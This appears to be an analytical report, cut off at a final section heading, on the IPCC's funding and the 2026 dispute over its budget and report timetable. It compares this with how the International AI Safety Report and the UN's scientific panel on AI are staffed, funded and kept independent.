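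| Comparison | Travel saved in 2020 (CHF million) | Travel saved in 2021 (CHF million) | Total (CHF million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 2017 to 2019 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 2019 alone | 3.2 | 3.8 | 7.0 |

The lower estimate is probably more accurate, since 2019 was an unusually busy year. Cash rose by CHF 10.4 million over the two years, so the fall in travel accounts for between half and two thirds of the increase.

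Some of this money was there only because spending had been delayed. The IPCC's *Audit of 2021 financial statements of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2022) reports that the IPCC had postponed many activities to 2022 and had advanced CHF 671,000 to institutions for meetings that hadn't taken place. At the end of 2021 the IPCC also had CHF 8.4 million in deferred revenue, which it couldn't treat as its own until it had done the work that donors had specified.

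### What carried AR6 through

Larger contributions from existing donors filled most of the gap. From 2017 to 2019 the fund received CHF 20.8 million in cash and spent CHF 19.8 million, so its cash balance rose. The IPCC published the three special reports and the methodology report in the same period. It needed its reserves only in 2017, when they fell by about CHF 0.6 million, and they mattered mainly because they gave donors time to respond.

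A few donors supplied much of the new money. France, Norway and the EU gave 6 per cent of recorded contributions in 2016 but 36 per cent of those for 2017 to 2022. The campaign to broaden the donor base did little to replace the American money. Donors that had never contributed before 2017 gave about CHF 1.9 million over the six years, less than 5 per cent of the total, and more than half of that came from Ireland and Portugal.

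The pandemic savings came too late to rescue the fund. With the income in the task group's worst case, the fund would have run out of cash in 2018, two years before the pandemic stopped the meetings. AR6 does not seem to have needed the savings afterwards either. If the IPCC had spent as much in each of 2020 and 2021 as it did in 2019, it would still have had about CHF 9 million at the end of 2021. Much of that money would have been tied to particular work, but in normal years the IPCC would also have completed more of that work and met more of the conditions attached to the money.

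The pandemic savings can't be fully separated from the larger contributions in the accounts. If the EU paid in advance for authors' travel and the authors then stayed at home, the same francs count both as a new contribution and as unspent travel money. The accounts also don't show why donors gave more. The Paris Agreement had raised interest in the IPCC's work, and AR6 was about to produce several reports that governments had asked for, so some of the increase might have come without the US cut. The Dutch announcement and Macron's speech are good evidence that the cut influenced those two governments, but for most of the others the only evidence is the timing. The totals also leave out the costs that host governments took over.

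The replacement money was also temporary. The last French and Danish instalments arrived in 2022. France then gave about half as much each year, and Denmark had made no new contribution by mid-2025.

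## Falling contributions since 2024 and the 2026 budget dispute

Recorded contributions rose to CHF 8.8 million in 2023 despite the end of the French and Danish instalments, then fell to 5.3 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025. Lower contributions from the European Union account for most of the fall in 2024. The fall in 2025 is almost exactly the size of the missing American contribution.

### The European Union's grants run out

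The donor list that the IPCC published for the Lima session gives these figures, in millions of Swiss francs:

| Donor | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 3.15 | 0.04 | −3.11 |
| Switzerland and Spain | 0.90 | 0.31 | −0.59 |
| UN climate convention | 0.66 | 0.23 | −0.43 |
| United States | 1.35 | 1.45 | +0.10 |
| All others | 2.75 | 3.26 | +0.51 |
| Total | 8.81 | 5.29 | −3.52 |

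The United States gave slightly more in 2024 than in 2023. Italy, UNEP and Ireland, which gave nothing in 2023, gave a combined CHF 512,000 in 2024.

The EU's figures probably reflect accounting rules more than any decision it took in 2024. By the end of 2023, the IPCC had apparently met the conditions on most of the money that the EU seems to have paid around 2020. If so, the 2023 total includes much of this earlier money, which exaggerates the drop in 2024. Excluding the EU, contributions fell 7 per cent, from CHF 5.7 million to 5.3 million.

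The IPCC also had plenty of cash then. Its accounts, which include a small scholarship fund, held CHF 19.6 million at the end of 2024, up from 18.1 million three years earlier. But it had no new EU grant to follow the old ones, and the donor list shows none up to mid-2025.

### The American money stops

The United States gave CHF 1.45 million in 2024 and nothing in the first half of 2025. Total contributions for 2025 were about CHF 1.5 million lower than in 2024. If the United States also paid nothing in the second half of 2025, the other donors together gave about as much that year as the CHF 3.84 million they gave in 2024.

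In 2017, by contrast, the other donors nearly doubled their contributions within the year. One likely reason is that the fund seemed close to running out then, whereas it began 2025 with CHF 17.8 million, so donors had little reason to hurry. Some donors may also have given more in 2025 while others gave less, leaving the total steady. Canada, for instance, gave more in the first six months of 2025 than in all of 2024.

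The US government announced in January 2026 that it would withdraw from the IPCC. It had already stopped paying, so the announcement did not reduce the fund's income further, but it does make a recovery less likely. After the 2017 cut, some American money returned within a year under the same president, but Congress would find it harder to fund an organisation that the government has left. However, a later president could rejoin without having to ratify a treaty. *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026) still counted 195 member countries two months after the announcement.

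The American withdrawal explains only part of the pressure on the budget, though Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026), a news report on the Bangkok session that March, links the two. The fund's deficit in 2025 was CHF 3.1 million, which reduced its cash to CHF 14.7 million. If the United States had given as much as in 2024, the deficit would still have been about CHF 1.7 million.

In Lima, governments noted "with concern" what they called an accelerating decline in contributions. The secretariat had already written to them in July 2025 to ask for more. According to its fundraising paper, the IPCC also cut staff travel, planned meetings back to back, found outside money for its pavilions at climate summits and left a junior post in the secretariat vacant. These measures save little compared with a deficit of CHF 3.1 million.

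By June 2026, 19 per cent of the approved budget had arrived, according to PINA, roughly twice what the fund had recorded a year earlier. Donors may have been giving more, or a few may just have paid early.

### Nine scenarios for 2026 to 2029

In March 2026 the secretariat gave governments a set of projections up to 2029. It combined three levels of spending with three levels of contributions, which makes nine scenarios. The spending levels, in millions of Swiss francs, are:

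| Spending level | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 8.8 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 32.9 |
| Significant cuts | 8.4 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 26.2 |
| Severe cuts | 8.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 17.4 |

Under business as usual, all meetings take place in person. Significant cuts would move many of them online from 2027, and severe cuts would move all of them.

On the income side, contributions either match spending, or are just high enough to finish AR7 with CHF 5 million left, or stay at the 2025 level. The secretariat would need the CHF 5 million to close down the IPCC's operations in an orderly way. The results are:

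| Contributions | Business as usual | Significant cuts | Severe cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match spending | 8.2 million a year needed | 6.6 million a year needed | 4.4 million a year needed |
| Minimum to finish AR7 with 5 million left | 5.8 million a year needed | 4.1 million a year needed | 1.9 million a year needed |
| Stay at 3.8 million a year | Cash gone by end of 2028 | 3.7 million left at end of 2029 | 12.5 million left at end of 2029 |

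The scenario in which nothing changes, with contributions at the 2025 level and normal spending, works out like this (CHF million):

| Year | Cash at start | Contributions | Spending | Cash at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 9.7 |
| 2027 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| 2028 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| 2029 | −0.1 | 3.8 | 6.7 | −3.0 |

The fund can't go into debt, so the IPCC would have to start cancelling activities during 2028, when it hopes to hold its approval sessions.

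The paper describes this scenario as a shortfall of CHF 17.7 million, which is the difference between spending and contributions before counting the cash in hand. After using all its cash, the fund would be CHF 3.0 million short over four years. To finish AR7 and keep the CHF 5 million reserve, it would need CHF 2.0 million a year more than it received in 2025. That would bring contributions to about the level that donors other than the EU gave in 2023. If the United States returned at its 2024 level and nothing else changed, the fund could complete the reports and end 2029 with about CHF 2.8 million, which is less than the reserve.

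These projections are more credible than those of 2017 because they allow for the IPCC's usual underspending. But they are based on budgets that provisionally schedule all three approval sessions for 2028. A later timetable would move some of their costs into 2029 and could push the Synthesis Report into 2030, which would add another year of secretariat costs.

Jim Skea told Inside Climate News that he had no "existential angst" about the finances and that the money should last through 2029 except in some of the worst cases. The projections mostly support him, since the IPCC runs out of cash before finishing AR7 in only one of the nine. But that projection is the only one that assumes donors give as much as they did in 2025 and the IPCC works as normal.

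### What online work would save

The severe cuts would bring spending down to about what the secretariat alone costs. From 2027 the IPCC would give up:

- all meetings in person, including the sessions that approve the reports
- science editing, translation and printing for every AR7 report
- Trust Fund money for the inventory software and emission factor database
- support for co-chairs, now CHF 50,000 a year when they ask for it
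- travel to outreach events, media training, interns and non-essential updates to the website

Under the significant cuts, the IPCC would meet in person only for the Panel's sessions, one Bureau session a year, the fourth lead author meeting for each report and two meetings of the Synthesis Report's writing team. The IPCC would still translate the summaries and glossaries, but not the full volumes. Compared with business as usual, the significant cuts would save CHF 2.7 million in 2027 and the severe cuts would save CHF 6.7 million.

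The pandemic showed that the IPCC can finish an assessment online. The Panel approved all three Working Group summaries for AR6 in online sessions, after a delay of a few months. But authors from developing countries were less likely than others to see benefits in virtual working.

Working Group I's survey measured how authors felt about working online, not the quality of what they wrote. There is no version of AR6 whose authors kept travelling, so the effect on quality can't be judged by comparison.

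AR6 is a fairly good precedent for the author meetings, because many of its authors had already worked together in person before the pandemic began. AR7 would be in a similar position in 2027, after the joint meeting in Paris and the two further Working Group I meetings in the 2026 budget. AR6 is not a precedent for dropping translation, because the IPCC translated AR6's reports into five languages despite the pandemic. Dropping it for AR7 would leave many officials unable to read, in their own language, a summary their government had approved.

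Online sessions have some advantages for governments. Lima drew delegates from 90 of the 195 member countries, according to the IPCC, and Bangkok drew 106. Templeton and Wilkins write that some members with limited resources stayed away from Bangkok because the report dates were not on the provisional agenda. Joining by video would have cost them far less. But delegates settle a lot in corridors and in small groups (the IPCC calls these "huddles"), and a government with one delegate and a poor connection can easily miss those discussions online.

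Cutting travel money for hybrid meetings would be unfair, because the people joining online would mostly be those whose governments couldn't pay for their travel. A fully online meeting treats everyone alike, except that time zones make the hours harder for some.

### How the report dates became a budget problem

Governments agreed on the timetables for the two previous assessments with little difficulty, according to *IPCC 63 reveals entrenched positions on AR7 workplan* by IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. For AR7, they failed to agree on one at six sessions in a row, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa.

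The Panel approved a 2026 budget in Lima in October 2025, so the budget did not fail six times. The approval let the authors continue without publication dates. Carbon Brief's notice of the December agreement treats the disputes over the budget and the publication dates as one, but governments kept them separate until the meeting in Addis Ababa.

The IPCC's procedures link the schedule and the budget. *Progress with timeline of AR7* (IPCC, 2026) reports that in Sofia the Panel undertook to settle both, along with the outlines, at its next session. At that session it agreed only on the outlines. Each annual budget after that funded another year of work without an agreed completion date.

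This became harder to sustain in Bangkok. Templeton and Wilkins note that the next budget, due for approval in October, would have to account for the expected workload. Skea had left the timetable off the agenda because he saw no sign that governments would change their positions. India replied that the inflexibility came from the IPCC's leadership. Saudi Arabia warned that waiting until October risked leaving the Panel without an approved budget. It was right, though it was also a party to the dispute and had some power over the outcome.

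In purely practical terms, the Panel could have adopted a 2027 budget without agreeing on the report dates. Every option discussed in October had Working Group I finishing in April or May 2028, so its authors would need much the same meetings in 2027 whichever option the Panel chose. But the other two groups must do most of their drafting in 2027 if they are to publish in 2028. A budget that paid for all their meetings would keep 2028 possible, and a smaller one could rule it out without anyone voting for a later date.

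### The case for 2028

Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes published in 2028 (Basu 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). The second global stocktake, whose conclusions are meant to guide national emissions targets and climate finance, ends that year at the COP33 climate summit. AR6 informed the first stocktake in 2023. Stocktakes take place every five years, so a volume published in 2029 could not inform one until 2033.

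Delays to the reports matter most to countries already suffering climate damage. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) quotes one Pacific climate envoy calling it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying them. The delay would affect the volumes on impacts and mitigation, the two most useful for adapting to climate change and cutting emissions.

But even the early dates may be too late for part of the stocktake. Its technical phase, in which experts examine the evidence, ends in June 2028. In Addis Ababa, India pointed out that, according to the Chair's own paper, it was no longer feasible to publish all three volumes by then. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed February, March and April 2028, but those dates were not on the final list. The countries that want early publication are therefore now mostly arguing for reports that ministers could use at the summit, after the technical discussion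 is over. Early publication would still be useful, but less so than when the dispute began in 2024.

### The case for more time

India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya have been the most vocal supporters of later dates, and Basu also lists China. They mainly argue that a compressed schedule excludes developing countries.

The most detailed version comes from Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia that is sympathetic to this camp. It reports an objection to one proposed schedule under which the final government reviews would follow one another almost without a break:

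- Working Group I: 20 December 2027 to 25 February 2028
- Working Group II: 25 February to 21 April 2028
- Working Group III: 24 April to 18 June 2028

The objection was that only developed countries would have the capacity to comment on the drafts. A large environment ministry can give each volume to a different team, but a small one might have the same two or three people reading drafts for six months while also preparing for the approval sessions and the UN climate talks.

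The same account raises the scientific problem that researchers would have less time to write papers for AR7. They often write with an assessment in mind once they know its outline. The time between then and the cutoff for new literature was 4.3 years for the fifth assessment and 4.2 for the sixth, but would be just over three for AR7. Developing countries would probably lose most, since their researchers already account for a small share of the literature.

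In Lima, India proposed scheduling rules that would prevent overlapping reviews and keep Panel sessions clear of the UN climate negotiations. Saudi Arabia, Kenya, South Africa and China supported the proposal and wanted at least three months for preparing and reviewing the final draft, and two more for governments to prepare for approval. According to Third World Network, the next day's revised timetable was almost the same and still ended in 2028.

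These concerns deserve to be taken seriously. The Wire Science, an Indian publication, reports that the Netherlands, Germany and France also had doubts about a shorter timetable at the first session on the subject, in January 2024. An informal IPCC group listed similar drawbacks, including less time to coordinate the three volumes. The Panel has also never agreed that its reports must fit the stocktake. According to Bomzan, who writes for Third World Network, the Panel considered the mismatch from 2017 onwards. The options were a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway, or the usual seven years with special reports for the stocktake. The task group on this ended in deadlock.

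Still, the argument about capacity has two weaknesses. First, the least developed countries and small island states have some of the smallest administrations in the world, yet they want the reports in 2028. If capacity were decisive, one would expect them to lead the call for later dates. Second, supporters of later dates accept May 2028 for Working Group I, which gives its authors about 33 months from their selection, compared with roughly 43 in AR6, a period that included a pandemic. These countries therefore seem to accept a tight schedule for the physical science but not for impacts and mitigation, where the findings affect policy more directly. Part of the reason is that one volume is easier to review in 2028 than three, but that is probably not the whole explanation for Saudi Arabia and Russia, which export a great deal of oil and gas.

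These countries also contribute little or no cash to the fund that pays for the participation they want to protect. Each meeting added for the sake of inclusion raises costs for Norway, Canada and the other regular donors.

### Addis Ababa

The 65th session met in Addis Ababa from 12 to 16 October 2026. Skea presented three possible timetables, two from the co-chairs and one that drew on submissions by Saudi Arabia and India. He set up a negotiating group under Brazil and Ireland on the second day, but it did not work late until the fourth. By then it had seven options, which it reduced to four:

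| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would deliver everything before COP33. Option 2 is a compromise in which only the mitigation volume would come after the summit. Russia called Option 3 "ideal" and thought there was little risk of losing authors or of the literature becoming outdated. Skea has been more concerned about the authors, and acknowledged to Inside Climate News that uncertain dates make their work harder.

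The Panel ran out of time, and Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening. The Panel had not agreed on a budget either. Skea called the meeting a "profound disappointment" but counted the four options as progress, since earlier sessions had been stuck on two. The approved budget ran only to the end of December, so the IPCC held millions of Swiss francs that it would have no authority to spend in the new year.

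### The agreement of 4 December

Governments met again online from 1 December to discuss only the timetable and the budget. Early on 4 December they agreed on a budget for 2027 and postponed the decision on the timetable to a session in Singapore in March.

According to La Nación, which carried a news agency report, the budget is about CHF 10 million and will let the authors go on meeting. A French diplomatic source said the governments opposed to publication in 2028 had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the IPCC's work. They dropped the proposal when countries from five continents resisted it and China changed its position. This is one side's account, but it fits those governments' incentives, because a partial budget would have made publication in 2028 much harder.

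The agreed sum is a fifth below the secretariat's forecast. If the IPCC spends nearly all of it, it can work almost normally, since the secretariat's business-as-usual projection for 2027 was CHF 9.8 million. If it spends two thirds, as in 2025, it will spend about CHF 6.7 million, slightly less than the secretariat's projection with significant cuts, in which most author meetings move online.

In its press release, the IPCC said that it could continue work "on all planned products" for AR7, and Skea described the outcome as a sign of resilience. But according to Carbon Brief, Robert Vautard, the French co-chair of Working Group I, told the newspaper *Le Figaro* that the press release was "optimistic", even "misleading". He agreed that the IPCC could continue, "but under very difficult conditions".

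The two accounts agree that work will continue but may differ on how long it can. Gerrit Hansen commented under Carbon Brief's notice that, from what she had heard, the decision allows work up to the next session and defers other important milestones. Robert McSweeney, who wrote the notice, replied that Carbon Brief had heard the same. This is hearsay, but if it is true, the press release leaves out something important. Technical support units would have to plan the year's author meetings with a budget for all of 2027 but clear permission to work only until March.

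The delay also makes the later dates more likely. Skea said in April that publishing all three volumes by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. Going by that deadline, supporters of the earlier dates have already lost, unless the authors can keep working to a 2028 schedule that the Panel has not approved.

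## How existing AI risk assessments are paid for

Two groups of experts produced international assessments of AI in a year or less, while governments argued for almost three years about when the IPCC should publish its next assessment. The UK government commissioned one of the AI assessments, the International AI Safety Report. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence (the AI panel), which the UN General Assembly set up in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

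Like the IPCC, both borrow most of their people from other institutions. But they have far fewer backers, and much less is known about what those backers give.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and how to reduce them. Governments asked for it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. For the latest edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an Expert Advisory Panel (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content.

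The secretariat provides operational support and is based in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to a press release from the Office of the Chair, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists nine secretariat members at the institute and others at Mila, an AI research centre in Montreal that Bengio founded.

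If the nine work on the report full-time and each costs CHF 100,000 a year, the middle rate used earlier for IPCC authors, Britain spends CHF 0.9 million a year on them. That is 13 per cent of what the IPCC's Trust Fund spent in 2025 and close to what Japan now pays for the inventories unit. The true figure could easily be lower, since the people named in the credits may work on the report only part-time, or higher if Britain also pays for writers and meetings.

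The contributors include people from the universities of Oxford and Maastricht, the think tanks Demos and the Carnegie Endowment, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. At least one is independent, so no employer is donating that person's time. Two others advised Bengio from February to July 2025, while he planned the edition, and then became consultants to the report team. Consultants normally charge fees, so the report may rely partly on paid work, unlike an IPCC chapter.

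The team has published much more often than the IPCC:

- May 2024: interim report, six months after the summit
- January 2025: first full edition
- October and November 2025: two short updates
- February 2026: second full edition, a year after planning began

Mila was involved from the start. When the UK government published the interim report, the institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) hosted the secretariat, which had one named member from Mila. Having a second host gives the report some protection if the UK government loses interest. But Mila's support may well depend on Bengio, so it could end if he is replaced as chair.

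Governments give their views through the advisers they nominate. A list published by the UK government shows that these advisers are a mix of officials and researchers. France nominated its national coordinator for AI, and Israel nominated the head of its national plan for AI infrastructure. Germany chose the head of a research centre, and India chose a professor. The advisers' usual employers presumably pay them while they advise, as employers do for IPCC authors.

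Nominating an adviser doesn't commit a government to the findings. The advisers can't veto a sentence, and no plenary session approves the text, so "backed by 29 countries" is a much weaker claim than the 195-member consensus behind an IPCC summary. Doing without plenary approval also saves money, as the IPCC budgets CHF 760,000 for four days of plenary.

### Choosing the AI panel's members

The AI panel has only 40 members. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees can't serve. Candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest when they are nominated, and members must continue to disclose them after they are appointed.

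The call ran for five weeks in the autumn of 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. About 1.5 per cent of applicants got a place, compared with 18 per cent of the nominees for AR7. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because anyone could apply to the AI panel but IPCC candidates must be nominated. Still, many experts were evidently willing to work unpaid, since the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described membership as "a non-remunerated position".

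The members have to take a substantial part in meetings, drafting and reviewing. If they give 15 per cent of their time, the assumption used earlier for IPCC authors, the donated work is worth this much a year:

- Time: 40 × 15% = 6 person-years
- Value: 6 × CHF 100,000 = CHF 0.6 million

Under the same assumptions, the figure for AR7's authors is CHF 10 million a year. The assumed 15 per cent is probably too low for the AI panel's first months, when members held more than 60 virtual meetings and a three-day in-person meeting.

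The United States became more hostile as the plan took shape. The UN General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. At the same meeting, according to the United Nations, the United States cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, so it was willing to vote alone that day. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the 40 names by an overwhelming vote, with the United States "strongly objecting", according to AP. The American delegate said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian regimes. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

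Two Americans serve on the AI panel despite their government's objection, which they can do because members serve in a personal capacity. American authors have likewise stayed with the IPCC.

### Who staffs it and where the money comes from

The Assembly gave the AI panel no budget of its own. In the founding resolution, it asked the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources and mandates", meaning without extra money. It also encouraged governments, foundations, financial institutions and the private sector to make voluntary contributions, including for travel by people from developing countries. It said that these contributions should be public.

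Most of the existing resources are people. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) names 21 who supported the work:

| Work | People | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications | 9 | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) |
| Editing and drafting | 3 | United Nations University |
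| Rapporteurs | 9 | Five UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union |

There is about one support person for every two members, although many of the support people must have other duties. Amandeep Singh Gill coordinates the secretariat as well as running ODET.

ODET is small and began with much less than it wanted. Its predecessor, the office of the UN's technology envoy, received $5.3 million in voluntary contributions between January 2021 and November 2024, according to the UN Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). The EU gave 34 per cent of the money, and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, gave 28 per cent. In November 2024 the envoy's office had nine staff and two vacancies. Three of the nine were junior professional officers, whose home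 governments normally pay for them.

To give the new office more secure funding, the Secretary-General asked for $2.7 million for 2025 and $3.4 million for 2026 from the UN's regular budget, which comes from dues that all members owe. He wanted the money to cover six posts that donors had been paying for and ten new ones. The Advisory Committee supported the six but advised against the ten, at least until ODET had worked out how its role differed from that of other UN bodies. The Assembly's budget committee followed this advice, according to *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

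ODET therefore started with six regular posts, yet nine of its people worked for the AI panel in 2026. Unless later budgets added posts, at least three of them must have been paid for another way. The Secretary-General's first proposal for 2026 included more money for ODET, a United Nations budget document shows. But he then lowered his request for the Secretariat's departments and offices as a whole to $3.24 billion and 11,594 posts, according to a later UN budget document.

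A place in the regular budget doesn't guarantee cash either. IISD reported that members were paying late or incompletely when they adopted the 2026 budget. At the launch of the AI panel's report in July, Secretary-General António Guterres said the UN had been required to return "unspent" money to members even when it had never received it. He said the Assembly had agreed the day before to stop this on a trial basis, according to an automatic transcript published by the UN.

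Voluntary contributions pay for some of the rest. In its report, the secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy created by the founder of eBay, for money and in-kind support. It says the AI panel could not have done its job without this support, but doesn't give amounts or specify which donors gave money and which gave in-kind support.

The cash needed is probably modest. At the IPCC's standard rate of CHF 4,000 a journey, bringing all 40 members to one meeting would cost CHF 160,000. Four meetings a year would cost CHF 640,000, less than the IPCC budgets for a single four-day plenary session.

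### A report in four months

The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa told reporters that the members, most of whom had never worked together, wrote it in "about a month and a half". The data ran to May, which she said already felt like a while ago. On one difficult test of expert knowledge, the best AI score had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. A seven-year assessment cycle would be too slow to track changes like that.

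The AI panel saved time partly by leaving out steps that the IPCC requires. It describes the preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of that consultation comes after publication. For AR6, the IPCC had to answer comments on two drafts before publishing.

Governments had no right to edit the text either. According to the UN's FAQ, the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The Assembly can question the co-chairs up to twice a year, and did so in June 2026, shortly before the release. Bengio said the lack of government approval was deliberate. People who had seen the "political wrangling" over IPCC summaries had advised the AI panel to keep the science separate from policy, which governments discuss at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

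Governments disagreed about that separation during the negotiations, as Oweke, a former negotiator for the developing countries' bloc, describes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the AI panel and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke adds that the resolution is vague because governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, which left the AI panel to write its own.

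By July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a summary in all six official UN languages and the full report in English and French. It can also issue short thematic briefs. Its next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

### The three assessments compared

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | AI panel |
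|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Trust Fund spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025 | British secretariat staff cost perhaps CHF 0.9 million a year (estimate) | UN staff time plus gifts; the donor list gives no amounts |
| Author pay | None from the IPCC; employers keep paying salaries | Most contributors have other employers; two advisers became consultants | None |
| Host of the staff | WMO for the secretariat; co-chairs' governments for most other staff | UK AI Security Institute, with Mila | ODET, with other UN bodies |
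| Government approval of text | Line by line for summaries | None; governments nominate advisers | None; the Assembly can question the co-chairs |
| Time per report | Nominally five to seven years per cycle | About a year | Four months for the preliminary report; yearly from 2027 |
| Largest single backer | United States, with 30 per cent of all cash since 1989, though it has stopped paying | UK government | Unclear, because the amounts given by donors are not listed |

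The IPCC is the most expensive of the three and the most open about its funding, since it lists what each donor gives. The AI panel lists only the names of four donors, which arguably meets the Assembly's demand that contributions be public but doesn't show whether one donor paid for nearly everything.

### Does the funding affect independence?

Researchers at a Swedish university made the sharpest criticism a week after the launch. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the report omitted the amounts and conditions of the donations and any declarations of the members' interests. They found it awkward that a body worried about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms depends on three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth. They said explicitly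 that this was not evidence of capture.

They do not oppose the project. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the AI panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, disclosed that it had received grants from the Omidyar Network.

They want the AI panel to publish full declarations of interests and set up a standing committee that can make members step aside from topics where they have a conflict. They also want the donors' money pooled, so that no government's gift pays for a particular output. Finally, they want a firewall between the scientific work and ODET, which has policy aims of its own. Publishing the amounts would cost almost nothing and should be the easiest of these to adopt. Pooling is sensible, but it wouldn't help much with only four donors. The IPCC already pools most of its cash and still lost more than a quarter of its income when one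 government stopped paying.

The UN's existing safeguards only partly address this. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests to the UN, and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The three editors from the United Nations University report to the AI panel on content and to their employer only on administration. According to the FAQ, the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work. These rules should make it harder for a donor or official to dictate a passage, but outsiders can't check for conflicts that members disclose only in private.

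Employers may matter more than donors. Oweke counts four members of the AI panel, or 10 per cent, whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The largest employer of AR7 authors employs 2 per cent of them. The AI panel pays nobody, so these four depend for their income on companies in the industry they are assessing. The panel does limit each affiliation to two members, so no company can have more than 5 per cent of the seats. Excluding company researchers altogether would be a mistake, because they know things about advanced systems that few others do.

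The dispute grew in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Such conflicts strengthen the case for publishing the members' declarations, though they don't show that anyone changed a finding.

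The Assembly's resolution also invites donations from the private sector without excluding AI companies, which could create a more obvious conflict of interest. None of the four donors is an AI company. The IPCC faced a milder version of this question when it considered business donations in 2017, and it kept governments as its main source of money.

### What the assessments cover

Tucker and colleagues also thought the preliminary report gave too much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks, and too little to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They wrote that these priorities mirrored the research agendas of some prominent members. They also disliked that the report presented a broad consensus without showing where its 40 authors disagreed.

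Ressa had described the consensus as a strength, saying at the launch that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation, so the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Both points are reasonable, but setting out competing positions properly takes time, and the AI panel had only six weeks to write. The panel says in the report that it did not try to cover every opportunity and risk.

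Funding the underlying research is a harder problem. The IPCC can rely on publicly funded climate research, but companies pay for much of the research that the AI assessments review. Tucker and colleagues point out that the AI panel warns about developers testing their own systems but then relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Bengio said at the launch that most of the money in AI is in private hands and that more independent research would help fill the gaps. More money for the AI panel's secretariat would not solve this, because the panel's job is to assess existing research.

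### How long the support will last

Before the first full edition of the British-led report appeared, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) considered who might take it over. It saw three possible hosts: the network of national AI safety institutes, which was the natural successor but had an uncertain future; the OECD, which had relevant experience but a limited membership; and the International Science Council, which had weaker funding. Two editions later, the main office is still in the British institute. A single government can keep a small team going, or close it, without negotiating with anybody.

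The AI panel has a wider funding base, but it is vulnerable in a different way because it relies on the UN's own finances. AEI, an American think tank, doubted early on that such a UN effort could find secure funding, because the UN depends heavily on its member states, above all the United States. The United States isn't one of the four named donors, so its objection in February has not visibly lost the panel a donation. But if American dues to the UN arrive late or not at all, the panel could lose the staff on loan from ODET and other UN bodies.

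Oweke says that shrinking donations have also led UN agencies to fight over mandates and lobby governments at each other's expense. He says governments did not want to give ODET the secretariat and preferred to draw on the agencies' joint working group on AI. ODET coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from several of those agencies. Any of these agencies could recall its staff if its own budget came under pressure.

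Donors don't yet know how long the AI panel will exist. The Assembly may decide whether to continue the panel at a review scheduled for 2027, the same year as the panel's first comprehensive report. According to IISD, the members' terms run from February 2026 to February 2029, so the decision could come about halfway through them.

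## Whether the IPCC's way of paying would work for AI

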